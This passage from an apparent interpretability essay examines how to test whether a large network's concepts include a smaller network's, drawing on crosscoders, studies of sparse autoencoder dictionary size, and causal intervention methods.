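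A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses on different inputs. The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of features that pointed in nearly the same direction, with one feature in each pair exclusive to each model. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts. Whether each pair counts as one concept or two depends on whether a concept is defined by its direction alone or also by how the model uses it.

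In each of these pairs, the models have the same architecture and one started from the other's weights. The check for false labels relies on this because it tests for the chat model's direction in the base model's activations. A small and a large model don't share a coordinate system, so applying the check to them would require fitting a new direction in the other model for each feature.

### Two dictionaries for one model

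Even if the labels were reliable, the number of features would depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They then inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured how well the modified autoencoders reconstructed the layer's activations.

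Some of the inserted features reduced the error because they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others increased it because the dictionary already had a similar feature, so the same information was added twice. Replacing the similar features with the inserted ones, rather than adding them, usually improved the reconstruction. Leask and colleagues sorted the features without testing every combination by classifying a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

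By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary (43%) were new compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary.

Many of the other features were finer versions of features in the smaller dictionary. Earlier researchers had seen one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three features for letters, digits and encoded text. But Leask and colleagues also found features that resembled several features in the smaller dictionary at once. In their example, a small dictionary might have six features, for three colours and three shapes, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine,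 one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even though they add no information.

Neither of these dictionaries contains the other, although both describe the same network. The small one has "blue" and the large one has "blue square". If a feature had to reappear in the other dictionary to count as included, this network would fail to include its own concepts. (The 0.7 threshold only just treats the two as related. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally long, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each.)

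To find out how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one of the larger dictionaries. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked out the feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may be more than a combination of coarser concepts.

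These experiments compare dictionaries of one model, so they don't directly test whether a large model contains a small one's concepts. They do show that a comparison between models has to rule out dictionary size as the cause of any difference. Someone who trained a 768-feature dictionary on a small model and a 1,536-feature dictionary on a large one could find hundreds of extra concepts in the large one, even if the two models were identical. Giving both models dictionaries of the same size can also skew the comparison. If the large model does represent more, its dictionary would have to be coarser, and could leave out fine concepts that the two models share. The autoencoders that Chen and colleagues transferred between model sizes don't avoid the problem, because each starts from a single dictionary of the small model.

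Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. A claim that one model's concepts are a subset of another's should therefore hold for several dictionary sizes. The rate at which features match between the two models should also be compared with the rate between two dictionaries of the same model.

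### Changing a feature to see whether the network uses it

A network could ignore a feature that matches one in another network. Showing that the network uses the feature, the strongest of the four claims in the theory section, requires an intervention.

One common method tests whether a network follows a simple algorithm. Take the sentence "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", which a language model should complete with "Anna". If Anna is the giver, the answer is "Ben". An algorithm could solve this task by recording whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned and then naming the other one. To test whether a model works this way, an experimenter would:

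1. Run the model on both versions of the sentence and record the activations at one layer.
2. Use an invertible map to convert the activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the giver's position.
3. Copy those coordinates from the second version into the first, and convert the result back into activations.
4. Run the remaining layers and check whether the answer changes from "Anna" to "Ben".

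The experimenter trains the map to make as many of these swaps as possible work, then measures its success rate on new examples.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if the map can be any invertible function. Their theorem assumes that the network solves the task, that it has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps, that no layer gives two inputs the same activations, and that every layer can still lead to every answer. Under these conditions, a perfect map exists between the network and any algorithm for the task. The activations identify the input completely, so a powerful map can compute the algorithm's answer after the swap and produce activations that make the network give that answer. Stitchers trained on labels can succeed in a similar way, by producing activations that the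 receiver never normally has.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether they could find one by training it. They used the book-giving task on four Pythia models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible nonlinear map, the swaps worked perfectly in untrained copies of all four models, even though the two smallest never learned the task. In the largest model, a linear map came close to perfect only after the model was fully trained, and the map's success roughly followed the model's accuracy.

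A small three-layer network gave similar results on a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal. Linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three. In an untrained copy, the most complex map still reached more than 80%. An algorithm that copied the first input before computing the answer was harder to fit. Success stayed around 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the nonlinear maps weren't powerful enough.

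A small network is an algorithm under the theorem, so a researcher using an unrestricted map could find it inside any large network that gives the same answers and meets the theorem's conditions. This could happen whether the large network's concepts include the small network's or compete with them.

Sutter and colleagues accept that restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem, but they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks encode information linearly, which may be false for some concepts. They recommend deciding case by case.

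Concept inclusion, though, suggests a limit on the map between the networks. If each of the small network's concepts is also a concept in the large network, then each of its features should have a single partner there. The map may then reorder and rescale features but not mix them, as a general linear map can. This limit depends on having found the right features, so part of the problem becomes choosing the right dictionary.

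Testing a map on new material is also a useful safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the swaps mostly failed. The map must have learned something about the particular names instead of a general code for the giver's position.

### What nested and rival concepts would look like

The toy classifiers show the expected results in the clearest cases. The small network has neurons for height and width, and each column describes a possible large network.

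| Measurement | Nested: height, width, colour | Overlapping: height, colour | Rival: area, aspect ratio, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation of a single large-network neuron with height and with width | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| $R^2$ for height and for width, using all the neurons | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Effect of changing one matched neuron | changes height or width | changes height | changes both height and width |

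Results from trained networks would be less clear-cut, so each would need a baseline, ideally a second small network trained from different starting weights. Inclusion would be the better explanation if the small network's features had single partners in the large network about as often as in the second small network, and if changing a partner affected the large network's output in the same way that changing the original feature affects the small network's output. An untrained large network should do much worse on both tests.

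Rival concepts would be the better explanation if far fewer of the small network's features had a single partner in the large network than in the second small network, but small groups of the large network's features still predicted each of the small network's features well. However, the result would be the same if the large network had only divided the small one's concepts more finely, for instance with separate features for terriers and spaniels where the small network has one for dogs.

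One way to distinguish these cases is to check whether the groups overlap. If the large network has divided concepts more finely, each of its features should help predict only one of the small network's features, as "terrier" does for "dog". If the networks use rival concepts, a single feature should help predict several, as area does for both height and width. Combinations such as "blue square" would also produce overlap, so it would count as evidence of rival concepts only if it persisted when the experimenter changed the size of the dictionaries.
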